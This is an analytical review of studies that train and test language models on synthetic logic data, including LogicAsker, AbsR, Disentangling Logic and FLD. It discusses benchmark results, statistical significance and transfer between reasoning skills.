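LogicAsker begins with 34 "atomic skills", equivalence laws and inference rules from propositional and predicate logic. It adds common fallacies, such as affirming the consequent. The rules are not strictly atomic, since some follow from others. For example, modus tollens is modus ponens applied to a rewritten premise.

Each propositional rule also has versions with quantifiers. In one version of modus ponens, both premises and the conclusion begin "for all x". In another, one premise and the conclusion begin "there is at least one x". The generator never puts "at least one" in both premises, because the premises could then be about different people. For example, "someone is tired" and "someone is a poet" don't imply that there is a tired poet.

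The following case uses LogicAsker's method and vocabulary:

1. Choose a rule. Disjunctive syllogism has the premises "P or Q" and "not P", and the conclusion Q.
2. Extend the chain. Modus tollens proves "not P" from "if P then R" and "not R", so these two replace "not P". The problem now has three premises and a proof depth of two.
3. Make false versions. Negating the conclusion gives a contradiction, "not Q". Replacing it with a new statement S gives an unrelated conclusion.
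4. Translate by template. P becomes "Linda is tired", Q "John is a poet", R "it is snowing" and S "Susan is running".

The model then receives three premises: Linda is tired or John is a poet; if Linda is tired, then it is snowing; and it is not snowing. It must determine whether a given conclusion follows. The correct answer is yes for "John is a poet" and no for "John is not a poet" and "Susan is running".

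The generator makes a fallacy by extending an invalid pattern with valid rules. For example, affirming a disjunct means concluding "not Q" from "P or Q" and "P". The generator could replace the premise "P" with "R" and "if R then P", so that a valid step to "P" comes before the invalid step to "not Q".

Wan and colleagues describe 208 "extended skills", of which 108 are for inference rules, 81 for equivalence laws and 19 for fallacies. Their generator produces three kinds of question about each valid rule (the true conclusion, a contradiction and an unrelated conclusion), and each kind counts as a separate skill. The 208 skills therefore cover 82 patterns, made up of 36 inference rules, 27 equivalence laws and 19 fallacies.

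This way of counting also makes "no" the correct answer to most questions. Only the 63 questions about true conclusions have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score 69.7 per cent. Wan and colleagues compare their results with 50 per cent, the score for random guessing, which makes a model that leans towards "no" look better than it is. The test in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments. It also puts every argument form into 14 families of templates, so testers can tell whether a model has trouble with a rule or with its wording.

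Two annotators checked 520 of LogicAsker's questions and rejected 18 of them (3.5 per cent), ten for bad grammar and eight for being unclear or ambiguous. They found none whose intended answer could not be derived.

### What the tests found

Wan and colleagues tested six models in 2024 on 25 questions for each of the 208 skills, 5,200 in all. They tried four kinds of prompt: the plain question, an instruction to think step by step, four worked examples of randomly chosen rules, and four worked examples of rules the model was weak on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

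| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Random examples | Weak-rule examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.75 | 96.60 | 97.98 | 99.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 92.06 | 93.62 | 96.13 | 96.67 |
| GPT-4o | 91.92 | 92.94 | 95.77 | 97.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.02 | 94.54 | 94.83 | 93.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.77 | 86.23 | 76.40 | 82.02 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 77.62 | 78.19 | 82.90 | 81.04 |

With the plain question, ChatGPT scored only about 8 points higher than always answering "no" would. Most of the models did worst on fallacies. In tests with an earlier version of LogicAsker, which Wang (2024) describes in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the open model Guanaco 33B got every fallacy wrong because it said "yes" to nearly everything.

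The researchers next took each model's ten weakest skills and generated 25 new questions per skill. Accuracy on these ranged from 10 to 71 per cent across models. New questions were needed because a score based on 25 questions has a standard error of up to 10 points, so some of the lowest of 208 scores will be low by chance.

Wan and colleagues highlight three weak skills for GPT-4, with scores of 60, 60 and 68 per cent. One is universal resolution. For example, if everyone will climb a mountain or is a police officer, and everyone is rich or will not climb a mountain, then everyone is a police officer or rich. GPT-4 accepted this type of conclusion only 60 per cent of the time.

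The full results include a lower score, 52 per cent, for universal generalisation. This rule lets one infer that something holds of everyone because it holds of x, but only if x stands for an arbitrary individual. A reader who takes x to be one particular person would rightly answer "no", so the low score may reflect an unclear question rather than a missing skill. Faulty questions could also affect GPT-4's results more widely, because its overall error rate of 2.25 per cent is lower than the share of questions that the annotators rejected, 3.5 per cent.

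Asking GPT-4 to think step by step could make its answers less logical. In one case, the premises were that if Linda is sad then it is sunny, and if it is sunny then Linda is sad. The question was whether it follows that it is not overcast. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 correctly answered no. With it, GPT-4 assumed that it was sunny, added that sunny weather excludes overcast weather, and answered yes. The generator had chosen "overcast" as an unrelated conclusion, although its meaning is related to "sunny".

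Performance on single rules also did not predict performance on chains of inferences. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99 per cent on questions requiring one inference to 76 per cent on those requiring nine, with 100 questions at each length. If each step had independently failed 1 per cent of the time, it would have answered about 91 per cent of the nine-step questions correctly.

### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

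In the LogicAsker paper, GPT-4o improved from 91.92 to 97.23 per cent with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, though the abstract mentions prompt examples and fine-tuning data together when it reports this gain of about 5 points. Randomly chosen examples raised GPT-4o to 95.77 per cent, so choosing examples of the rules it was weak on added only about 1.5 points. For Llama 3 and ChatGPT, the random examples worked better.

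GPT-4's results on universal resolution suggest that the prompts elicited an existing ability. Its score on the valid version was 60 per cent with the plain question, 36 per cent with the step-by-step instruction, 8 per cent with random examples and 100 per cent with weak-rule examples. Four examples are more likely to have changed how the model interpreted the question than to have taught it a new rule of logic so completely, or removed one.

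Wan and colleagues fine-tuned only ChatGPT. They trained one copy on 5,200 new cases covering all the skills, which raised its LogicAsker score from 77.62 to 99.50 per cent. A second copy, trained on 2,800 cases covering ChatGPT's weak skills, reached 97.83 per cent. These tests are in-distribution, with the same templates and excess of "no" answers as the training data, so the scores do not show that the model learned the rules.

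The second copy could have given evidence of transfer to unseen rules. If it had trained only on the ten weakest skills, these could account for at most 4.8 points of its 20-point gain, and the rest would have come from skills left out of training. But 2,800 cases could also cover 112 skills, more than half the list, with 25 cases each. Separate scores for trained and untrained skills would have shown how much transferred, but Wan and colleagues compared only the totals.

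### Three and eight more questions on LogiQA

LogiQA was a much harder test of transfer. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) collected questions that experts wrote to test people's reasoning, so none came from LogicAsker's templates. On its 651 test questions, ChatGPT scored 40.55 per cent before fine-tuning, 41.01 per cent after training on all skills and 41.78 per cent after training on weak ones. Wan and colleagues took this as a sign that LogicAsker's benefits generalise.

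In whole questions, ChatGPT went from 264 correct answers to 267 and 272, gains of three and eight. The standard error of the original score is

√(0.4055 × 0.5945 / 651) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. Both gains, 0.46 and 1.23 points, are smaller than that. Treating the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is about 2.7 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the larger gain runs from −4.1 to +6.6 points. The training could have helped noticeably, done nothing or done harm.

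The paired test that Miller recommends would be more precise, but it requires the number of answers that changed from wrong to right (b) and the number that changed from right to wrong (c), which can't be calculated from the percentages. The gain is b − c questions, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c). For a gain of eight to exceed 1.96 standard errors, no more than 16 answers could have changed in total, for example 12 that improved and 4 that worsened. That would be surprisingly few after training on thousands of examples. If 40 had improved and 32 had worsened, the standard error would be 8.5 questions, larger than the gain. A gain of three could not pass this test even if no answer had worsened.

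More questions would help too. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect a true gain of δ with 80 per cent probability, using the usual 5 per cent significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

Here v is the variance of the difference in score on each question. For answers marked right or wrong, v is close to the proportion of questions that only one of the two models gets right. If this is one in nine, as in Miller's example, detecting a gain of 1.23 points would take about 5,800 questions, and detecting a gain of 0.46 points would take about 41,000. With 651 questions, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 3.7 points or more.

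The complete LogiQA dataset has 8,678 questions, enough for the larger gain under this assumption. Even the later edition, with 15,937 entries according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, would not be enough for the smaller gain. Wan and colleagues could also have trained several copies of ChatGPT to measure the differences between training runs. Ontañón and colleagues had noticed such differences with LogicInference, especially in their largest models.

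LogiQA also tests reading and general knowledge, so the result does not rule out transfer from training on rules. Researchers later used LogiQA to test models trained on the FLD corpora, which have longer proofs and distractors.

### Later tests of transfer between logical skills

*LogicBench* (2024) covers 25 patterns, including reasoning about what is normally true, and puts them into short stories. In one, James's mother says that if he forgets his sweater, he will catch a cold. He doesn't catch a cold, so by modus tollens he did not forget the sweater. ChatGPT's answer rejected this conclusion because something else might have prevented the cold. That answer treats the "if" as a rule of thumb, as people often do in conversation. After fine-tuning on an enlarged version of LogicBench, T5-large improved by about 2 per cent on average on FOLIO and LogicNLI, another logic test, but its performance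 on LogiQA and ReClor was only "competitive". This evidence of transfer is no clearer than what Wan and colleagues found.

A more informative method is to leave out one rule at a time during training and test the model on it. *MatheMagic* (2025) did this with altered rules of arithmetic, which a model had to work out. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on eight alterations and tested it on a ninth. Accuracy on the held-out rule often fell, in one case by 25.5 points, and for another rule it rose by only 0.4 points. They concluded that the model had memorised superficial patterns. Their tasks were not deductive, so logic rules might give a different result.

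Another improvement is to compare logic data with an equal amount of other artificial data. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained small models on derivations from 247 rules before any ordinary text. Other models started with sorting and set operations, with nested brackets, or with no artificial data. After all the models had trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, the logic-trained model averaged 87.4 per cent on 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3 per cent for the bracket-trained model and 77.3 per cent for the one with no artificial data.

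The comparison suggests that logic data can provide a benefit that other structured data does not. But Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with artificial pretraining had reached 80 per cent, which favours those models over the model without such pretraining. The tasks also tested skills such as word formation and reading comprehension rather than deduction.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), the closest successor to LogicAsker's fine-tuning experiment, tests three skills separately. The first is translating a sentence into logical symbols. The second is building a countermodel, a small imaginary world that shows an argument is invalid. For the argument "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; so Zindle is a rath", one countermodel has two uffish creatures, a rath and Zindle, who is not a rath. The third skill is judging which of six conclusions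 follows from some premises. One could do this by translating the premises and looking for countermodels, so one might expect training on the first two skills to improve the third.

Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with LoRA on 100,000 examples of each of the first two skills, separately and together. They then tested every version on 300 English questions per skill, with these percentages correct:

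| Training | Translation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Translation | 95.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Countermodels | 4.3 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| Both | 95.7 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

The 3-point gain in validity after translation training amounts to nine questions, close to one standard error. The 15-point fall after training on both skills is too large to be noise, but it came mostly from responses that chose no answer, so it does not mean the model became worse at logic. The model chose one or more of the listed conclusions in 97.3 per cent of its responses before training, but in only 61.0 per cent after training on both skills. In the rest, it often copied out the options or wrote repetitive derivations that never reached an answer. Among the responses that chose a conclusion, accuracy was 37.7 per cent before training and 35.0 per cent afterwards.

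Rabern and colleagues therefore measured transfer better than Wan and colleagues by separating wrong judgments from failures to answer. The separation is imperfect, because the questions that the trained model answered may have been easier or harder than the others. The model's training data also contained no validity questions or general instructions, so it was likely to drift somewhat towards the trained formats. Adding ordinary instruction data to the training mix would show whether the two skills help with validity when the model still chooses an answer.

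## Abstract-reasoning data: general facts and logic without content (2024)

LogicAsker's templates put rules of logic into sentences about particular people, so a model could learn the sentences along with the rules. Two later papers tried to train "abstract" reasoning, but they used the word differently. *Meaningful Learning* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean applying one general fact to many cases, such as working out what acid will do to rock and to skin from the fact that acid is corrosive. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean reasoning over symbols that have no content, as in "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz". Training on general facts raised scores on several ordinary tests, mainly of science and common sense. Training on bare symbols carried over poorly to the same logic in English, although other studies had more success with data that kept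 more of the language.

### A dataset of general facts

Xiong and colleagues sampled 4,613 statements about different concepts from GenericsKB, a collection of more than 3.4 million general statements such as "Dogs bark". They had GPT-4 write one to three multiple-choice questions for each statement. The statement had to explain the correct answer without appearing in the question or the options. For "Unusual conditions affect behavior", one question was about what is most likely to change a person's shopping habits (a holiday season with sales), and another was about what is most likely to produce atypical results in a psychological study (a stressful event). GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation of each answer, guided by the statement.

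The resulting dataset, AbsR, has 9,010 training questions. Each question appears twice, once with its fact and once without, which makes 18,020 training examples. The model has to produce the same explanation and answer both times. If X is the question, r the fact and Y the response, the training method, MeanLearn, in effect minimises

−Σ log P(Yₜ | X, earlier words of Y) − Σ log P(Yₜ | X, r, earlier words of Y),

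where Yₜ is the next word of the response. The examples with the fact show the model how to use it, and the examples without the fact train the model to manage on its own.

These facts are not inference rules. "Dogs bark" is true even though some dogs don't, so it does not strictly follow that a particular dog barks. Some of the facts are also hardly general. One is that Windows Notepad can display cookie files, and the question paired with it is which application can open cookie files. Such an example supplies knowledge but leaves the model very little to infer.

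### What the training improved

Xiong and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 8B and two sizes of Orca-2, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra training on reasoning examples. They tested the models on 200 new AbsR questions and seven other benchmarks, which cover exams, reading comprehension, common sense, science, general knowledge and the difficult tasks in BBH. LLaMA-3's average accuracy rose from 66.20 to 67.12 per cent. The table lists the averages for Orca-2, including versions trained without part of the method.

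| Training | Orca-2 7B | Orca-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.84 | 60.34 |
| MeanLearn | 65.28 | 64.23 |
| MeanLearn without the facts | 62.44 | 61.08 |
| MeanLearn without the explanations | 61.07 | 57.46 |
| Explanations written without the fact | 62.40 | 60.03 |

The MeanLearn scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.34 points, so the gains exceed the variation between runs. Xiong and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-3 gained less because it already stored more knowledge and had more to forget.

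The last row of the table is the most useful control, in which GPT-4 wrote new explanations from the questions and correct answers but without the facts. With these explanations, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.56 points instead of 3.44. The questions, answers and format were the same, so most of the original gain seems to depend on what the explanations contained. Wan and colleagues had no such comparison for LogicAsker.

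The 13-billion-parameter result for this control is less reliable. Its scores match the untrained model's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tests, which is very unlikely after real training. The results table also gives Vicuna 13B and WizardLM 13B identical accuracies, so a copying error is plausible.

Orca-2 7B improved most on the tests that depend most on knowledge, rising from 79.19 to 86.67 per cent on the easier science questions and from 71.58 to 76.59 per cent on common sense. It gained only 1.13 points on BBH, and its score on AGIEval, which includes civil service examination questions, fell slightly from 38.57 to 38.15 per cent. Xiong and colleagues noted that scores improved less on the harder tests.

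Xiong and colleagues also report a gain in mathematics, although AbsR contained no mathematics examples. Orca-2 7B's average over five mathematics subjects rose from 30.8 to 34.6 per cent. About two thirds of this gain came from abstract algebra, where the score rose from 23 to 36 per cent. These questions have four options, so the model started below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on elementary mathematics did not change.

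### What AbsAcc measures

To measure abstract reasoning separately from ordinary accuracy, Xiong and colleagues defined abstract reasoning accuracy, or AbsAcc. It is the share of facts for which a model answers every linked question correctly:

AbsAcc = (facts with every question answered correctly) / (all facts).

Suppose three facts have three, two and two questions. A model answers two of the first fact's questions correctly, none of the second's and both of the third's. Its accuracy is 4/7 (57 per cent), but its AbsAcc is 1/3 (33 per cent).

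Xiong and colleagues first applied the measure to the dataset from *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which has 21,324 questions about causes and effects. Each question has two options and a general fact that explains the answer. In one, Tom holds a copper block and heats it over a fire, and the model must choose between his fingers feeling burnt and the block staying the same. The general fact is that copper conducts heat well. Xiong and colleagues kept only the 13,045 questions that shared a fact with at least one other question, which covered 5,608 facts. Every model's AbsAcc was much lower than its accuracy, while the reported gap for people was only 2.1 points. They concluded that the models could answer questions without grasping the facts behind them.

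However, AbsAcc would be much lower than accuracy even if a model's errors had nothing to do with the facts. There are about 2.33 questions per fact. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it will answer all the questions about a fact correctly with probability of roughly p^2.33. Xiong and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their figures allow it:

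| | Accuracy (%) | AbsAcc (%) | AbsAcc expected from independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 51.67 | 24.82 | 22 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 68.45 | 42.94 | 41 |
| Orca-2 7B | 74.23 | 51.19 | 50 |
| Orca-2 13B | 79.83 | 59.47 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.25 | 66.08 | 65 |
| People | 92.00 | 89.90 | 82 |

The formula uses the average number of questions per fact. If some facts have two questions and the rest have three, the expected values change by at most about one point. Independent errors therefore account for nearly all of the gap for every model.

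Missing facts would have the opposite effect, raising AbsAcc for the same accuracy, because a model's errors would cluster on the facts it lacked. A model that answered every question correctly about the facts it had, and guessed on the rest, would have an AbsAcc of about 73 per cent at GPT-3.5's accuracy, 7 points more than GPT-3.5 scored. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models lack the facts. They may have the facts and apply them unreliably, as Xiong and colleagues also suggest, or the questions may be difficult for unrelated reasons.

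People's AbsAcc is about 8 points higher than it would be if their errors were independent, so their errors seem to cluster. But their AbsAcc may not be comparable with the models'. Du and colleagues measured the 92 per cent human accuracy on 200 questions chosen at random from the whole dataset. A sample that small would contain only about one pair of questions on the same fact, too few to calculate AbsAcc.

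Xiong and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they knew each fact. Orca-2 13B answered yes for only 12.78 per cent of the facts, compared with 70.32 per cent for LLaMA-2 13B, the model it was trained from. They inferred that Orca-2 had lost knowledge while learning to reason. But their prompt described Orca-2 as a cautious assistant, which may have made it less likely to answer yes.

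After training with MeanLearn, AbsAcc rose by more than accuracy, which Xiong and colleagues took as a sign that abstract reasoning had improved. For Orca-2 7B, average AbsAcc over the eight tests went from 48.86 to 53.39 per cent. Most of these tests don't list a general fact for each question, so the researchers had another model group similar questions. Before training, accuracy was 61.84 per cent, and raising it to the power of about 1.49 gives the AbsAcc score (0.6184^1.49 is about 0.489). Applying the same exponent to the accuracy after training gives an AbsAcc of 53.0 per cent, so nearly all of the rise follows from the gain in accuracy.

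### The same formulas with and without content

Hua and colleagues studied abstraction in the sense of removing content. They used a program to generate 256 propositional logic formulas at four levels of difficulty. They made five abstract versions of each by replacing its variables with random strings of letters, and had Claude 3 Opus write five versions in each of 11 topics, such as geography or religion. The answer to each problem is "true", "false" or "cannot be determined".

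In one abstract problem, the premises are that (vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz and that ybyz is false, and the task is to find the value of caunc. Neither vxkgr nor caunc can be true, so the answer is "false". In the geography version, which has the same logic, an area will have tall, steep mountains if uplift or powerful erosion has shaped it. The area has no such mountains, so powerful erosion has not shaped it. Someone who knows that erosion also wears mountains down might hesitate to draw that conclusion.

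Before any fine-tuning, content helped some smaller models and hindered larger ones. A later edition of *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores out of 100 on deductive problems. At the second level of difficulty, LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 52 on abstract problems and between 66 and 77 on problems about specific topics. GPT-4o scored 98.5 on abstract problems but only 63 to 75 on those about specific topics.

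Part of GPT-4o's difficulty may come from mistakes in the English versions. One formula about an opera includes the rule that if the orchestra played flawlessly or the tenor forgot his lines, the performance went smoothly. Claude's English version changes the conclusion to the performance not going smoothly. This mistake doesn't affect the final answer, but similar ones could change others. Human annotators checked a sample of 220 problems per level. All of them matched their formulas at the first three levels, and 96.36 per cent did at the fourth. Mistakes would have to be much more common than that to explain a gap of 24 points or more.

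Hua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and three Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on the 1,280 abstract problems and another on 1,280 problems sampled from all the topics. They also trained copies of GPT-3.5 on 1,280 problems from a single topic.

- **Abstract problems:** The models did well on abstract problems but poorly on problems with content, especially at the harder levels. Larger models gained only slightly more from this training than smaller ones.
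- **Mixed topics:** The models improved greatly on both abstract problems and problems with content. Larger models gained more, and GPT-3.5 was almost perfect at the two easiest levels of problems with content.
- **A single topic:** GPT-3.5 did about as well as it did after training on mixed topics, and sometimes better.

The exception was at the hardest level, where Qwen 14B did slightly better on problems with content after training on abstract problems than after training on mixed topics. Hua and colleagues suggest that symbols may make the underlying pattern easier to find when a problem is very complex.

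In these experiments, problems with content were better training data than abstract ones. But all the training and test sets used the same 256 formulas, so the results only show transfer to new wording. A model that had learned which answer goes with each formula could do well on every test without applying a rule. One in eleven of the test problems with content was also in the mixed-topic training set, which gave training on that set a small advantage of at most about 4.5 points for a model that would otherwise have scored 50.

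The single-topic result also makes it unlikely that the variety of topics explains the improvement. A more likely explanation is practice at finding the logic in English text. The abstract problems use arrows and strings of letters, so a model trained on them never has to find a formula in a paragraph of English. It may therefore fail on problems with content because it can't translate them, rather than because it can't apply the rule.

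### Invented words in ordinary sentences

If reading is the obstacle, removing familiar words but keeping English sentences should work better than removing both. Removing familiar words makes sense because both people and models judge arguments more accurately when the content supports the logic, according to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). The models' internal mechanisms may explain the problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites evidence that models learn mechanisms for reasoning independently of content, but that these are entangled with their knowledge of the world.

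In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) trained models on syllogisms made from invented words. A syllogism has two premises, each starting with "all", "some" or "no", that share one term. For example, if all siameses are cats and some felines are not cats, then some felines are not siameses. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 lead to a conclusion. Each model had to choose from eight possible conclusions and "Nothing follows".

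The researchers then tested the models on syllogisms with real words. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3 8B scored 30.31 per cent when it reasoned step by step, mainly because it almost never answered "Nothing follows". After fine-tuning, it scored 96.25 per cent. On valid syllogisms whose conclusions are false in the real world, its score rose from 52.59 to 99.38 per cent. So training on invented words transferred almost completely to real ones and removed the bias towards believable conclusions.

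Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, scored nearly as high, at 92.97 per cent, but the scoring accepted any response that included a correct conclusion. Pythia contradicted itself in 73.91 per cent of its responses, usually by adding "Nothing follows" to another conclusion. LLaMA-3 contradicted itself in only 0.31 per cent.

Longer problems were harder for both models. LLaMA-3, trained only on problems with two premises, scored 99.05 per cent on those, 94.17 per cent with three premises and 85.36 per cent with four. Bertolazzi and colleagues could not rule out that the model was using sophisticated pattern matching. Its training covered all 64 pairs of premises, so the experiment did not test transfer to unseen rules. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports that models likewise trained on syllogistic logic with invented words generalised consistently to some forms of argument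 but struggled with others.

Comparing this with Hua and colleagues' results suggests that a model needs familiar sentences more than familiar words. But the two experiments also differ in their logic and models, among other things. A direct test would train the same model on the same formulas in three forms: symbols, English sentences with invented words, and English sentences with real words.

Success with invented words also depends on having the premises in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tests whether a model fine-tuned on nonsense statements can draw conclusions from them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above chance, but putting the same statements in the prompt worked much better. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may not have required logic, because a model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may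 produce "All X include Z" just by associating the terms. With "some" in place of "all", the same association gives an invalid conclusion.

### Abstraction as a step in the solution

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) trained models to turn English problems into symbols while solving them, using school arithmetic questions from the GSM8K dataset. For example, if a problem says that Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, AbstRaL replaces the numbers with the symbols in0 and in1. The model then breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each in English, using the symbols instead of numbers. One program extracts the resulting equation, out0 = in0 + in1, and another puts the numbers back and solves it.

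The models first learned this format by supervised fine-tuning and then practised it with reinforcement learning. They received one reward for a correct answer and another for equations close to the reference solution:

reward = maximum × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer version).

The edit distance is the number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's equations into the reference ones, so a nearly correct set of equations still earns part of the reward.

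Gao and colleagues tested the models on altered GSM8K problems. The table compares the percentage correct for the smallest and strongest models with the results of reinforcement learning on ordinary worked solutions.

| Model and training | New names and numbers | Useless condition added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary solutions | 32.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 44.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary solutions | 88.1 | 81.5 |
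| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 90.2 | 82.3 |

The benefit was large for the small model and slight for the stronger one. The small model still scored 43.6 per cent on new names and numbers when it did every step itself, so the benefit did not come mainly from the equation solver and other outside tools. Most of the small model's ability to ignore useless conditions came from listing the smaller questions and quoting the relevant conditions. When Gao and colleagues removed these steps from the training solutions, its score on problems with a useless condition fell from 36.5 to 23.6 per cent.

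Gao and colleagues also trained the models to write the equations immediately, with no English in between. On new names and numbers, the small model's score fell from 44.6 to 23.1 per cent and the larger one's from 90.2 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers think the scores fell because most of the reasoning in the models' earlier training was in English. Symbols may work better when plenty of ordinary text follows them. Cheng and colleagues trained small models on formal derivations first and on English afterwards. These models reached 80 per cent average accuracy on language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than models that started with English.

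AbstRaL also produced some transfer outside school arithmetic. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BBH from 43.7 to 54.8 per cent, compared with 46.0 per cent after reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions. Both methods used reinforcement learning on the same problems, so the format of the solutions probably accounts for much of the gain. But the AbstRaL model improved by only 0.4 points on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and by no more than 0.6 points on any of the four subject groups in MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

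## Corpora built from a complete set of rules: FLD and Additional Logic Training (2023 to 2024)

RuleTaker and LogicAsker use rules hand-picked by their makers, and a model trained on them may fail on any rule left out. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) sought a theoretical basis for choosing the rules. Their corpus, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), builds its proofs from a small set of inference rules that can derive every other rule of first-order predicate logic. A year later, the same team trained LLaMA-3.1 70B on an extended version, and its average score over 31 benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. The largest gains came on tests that closely resemble the training problems, and training on the older RuleTaker data produced more than half of the average gain.

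### What completeness guarantees

Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that first-order logic has complete sets of rules, which are enough to prove every valid argument. Morishita and colleagues call the rules in their set "axioms", and most of them introduce or remove a single logical word. For example, one derives "A" from "A and B", and another, modus ponens, removes an "if".

Any other valid rule can then be replaced by a proof. Take the rule that combines two implications into one:

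1. If A then B. (Premise)
2. If B then C. (Premise)
3. A. (Assumption)
4. B. (From 1 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. C. (From 2 and 4, by modus ponens)
6. If A then C. (From 3 to 5: since assuming A leads to C, "if A then C" holds without the assumption)

A model not trained on this rule could still reach the rule's conclusion through three steps it was trained on. Morishita and colleagues therefore argue that mastering the axioms leads to mastering other rules.

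Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists for every valid conclusion, but it doesn't limit the proof's length or give a quick way to find it. A model could apply each axiom correctly and still be unable to put ten of them in the right order. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer these axioms, because many other sets of rules are complete too. Only experiments with neural networks can show whether practice with axioms transfers better than practice with other rules.

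### From a formula to English

Unlike RuleTaker's generator, FLD's builds the proof first, which lets it control the rules and the depth. A small problem might develop like this:

1. Choose a rule. Modus ponens derives S from R and "if R then S".
2. Extend the proof. The generator can go forward, by adding a rule that uses S as a premise, or backward, by adding a rule that derives one of the existing premises. Here it goes backward and derives R from "P and Q" and "if P and Q, then R". The proof now has three starting facts and a depth of two.
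3. Add distractors. These include formulas similar to the ones the proof needs, sentences with one word swapped, and the starting facts of an unrelated proof.
4. Translate. Each formula has several templates, such as "If A, then B" and "A leads to B", and the program fills them with random phrases. P becomes "an earthquake occurs", Q "the year ends", R "the hamburger runs" and S "Peter answers".

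The model receives the facts and the hypothesis "Peter answers" in English. It must write out the proof and then label the hypothesis proved, disproved or unknown. To make a "disproved" problem, the generator negates the hypothesis, and to make an "unknown" problem, it deletes some of the starting facts. The three labels are equally common.

Real FLD problems are stranger than this one. In one, part of the proof shows that a factotum does not tinge. If it did, the balbriggan would be a Zinzendorf, but two other facts imply that the balbriggan is not a Zinzendorf. General knowledge doesn't help with such a problem, as the designers intended.

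These problems were hard for the models of 2023. GPT-4, with ten worked examples in its prompt, labelled 52.4 per cent of them correctly, but got both the label and the proof right for only 12.8 per cent. It seldom answered "unknown", even when that was the correct label. After fine-tuning on 30,000 FLD problems, T5-base, a much smaller model, labelled 91.6 per cent correctly and got both the label and the proof right for 75.8 per cent.

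### Do the axioms transfer better than other rules?

To test their argument, Morishita and colleagues trained copies of T5-base on different corpora and compared how well the training transferred. Each copy trained on about 30,000 problems from one corpus, learning to write proofs one step at a time. It then trained on 300 problems from a second corpus, to learn that corpus's way of dividing a proof into steps, before being tested on it.

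Three of the training corpora came from FLD's own generator. One used the axioms and another used only if-then rules. The third consisted of single-step proofs, using rules that other researchers had picked for their value in critical thinking. The table gives the percentage of problems where both the answer and the proof were correct.

| Tested on | No logic training | RuleTaker | If-then rules | Critical-thinking rules | Axioms |
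|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 70.1 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| RuleTaker, paraphrased | 64.3 | 91.3 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 72.9 |
| RuleTaker, birds and circuits | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| If-then rules | 58.4 | 66.7 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 80.7 |
| Critical-thinking rules | 71.9 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Axioms | 54.7 | 54.5 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Average | 62.6 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 81.3 |

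Training on the axioms produced the best average. The axiom-trained model's most impressive result was 93.6 per cent on the critical-thinking rules, almost as high as the score of the model trained on those rules. Training on RuleTaker gave no benefit on the axiom problems.

The comparison between axioms and if-then rules is the best controlled, because the same generator produced both corpora. The two models scored within a point of each other on the first two RuleTaker tests. The axiom-trained model did much better on the birds and circuits problems, but the researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

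Even a clear advantage for the axiom corpus could come from variety rather than completeness, since it has about ten kinds of rule and the if-then corpus has two. A better comparison, which Morishita and colleagues did not try, would use an equally varied but incomplete set of rules, such as the axioms with one left out.

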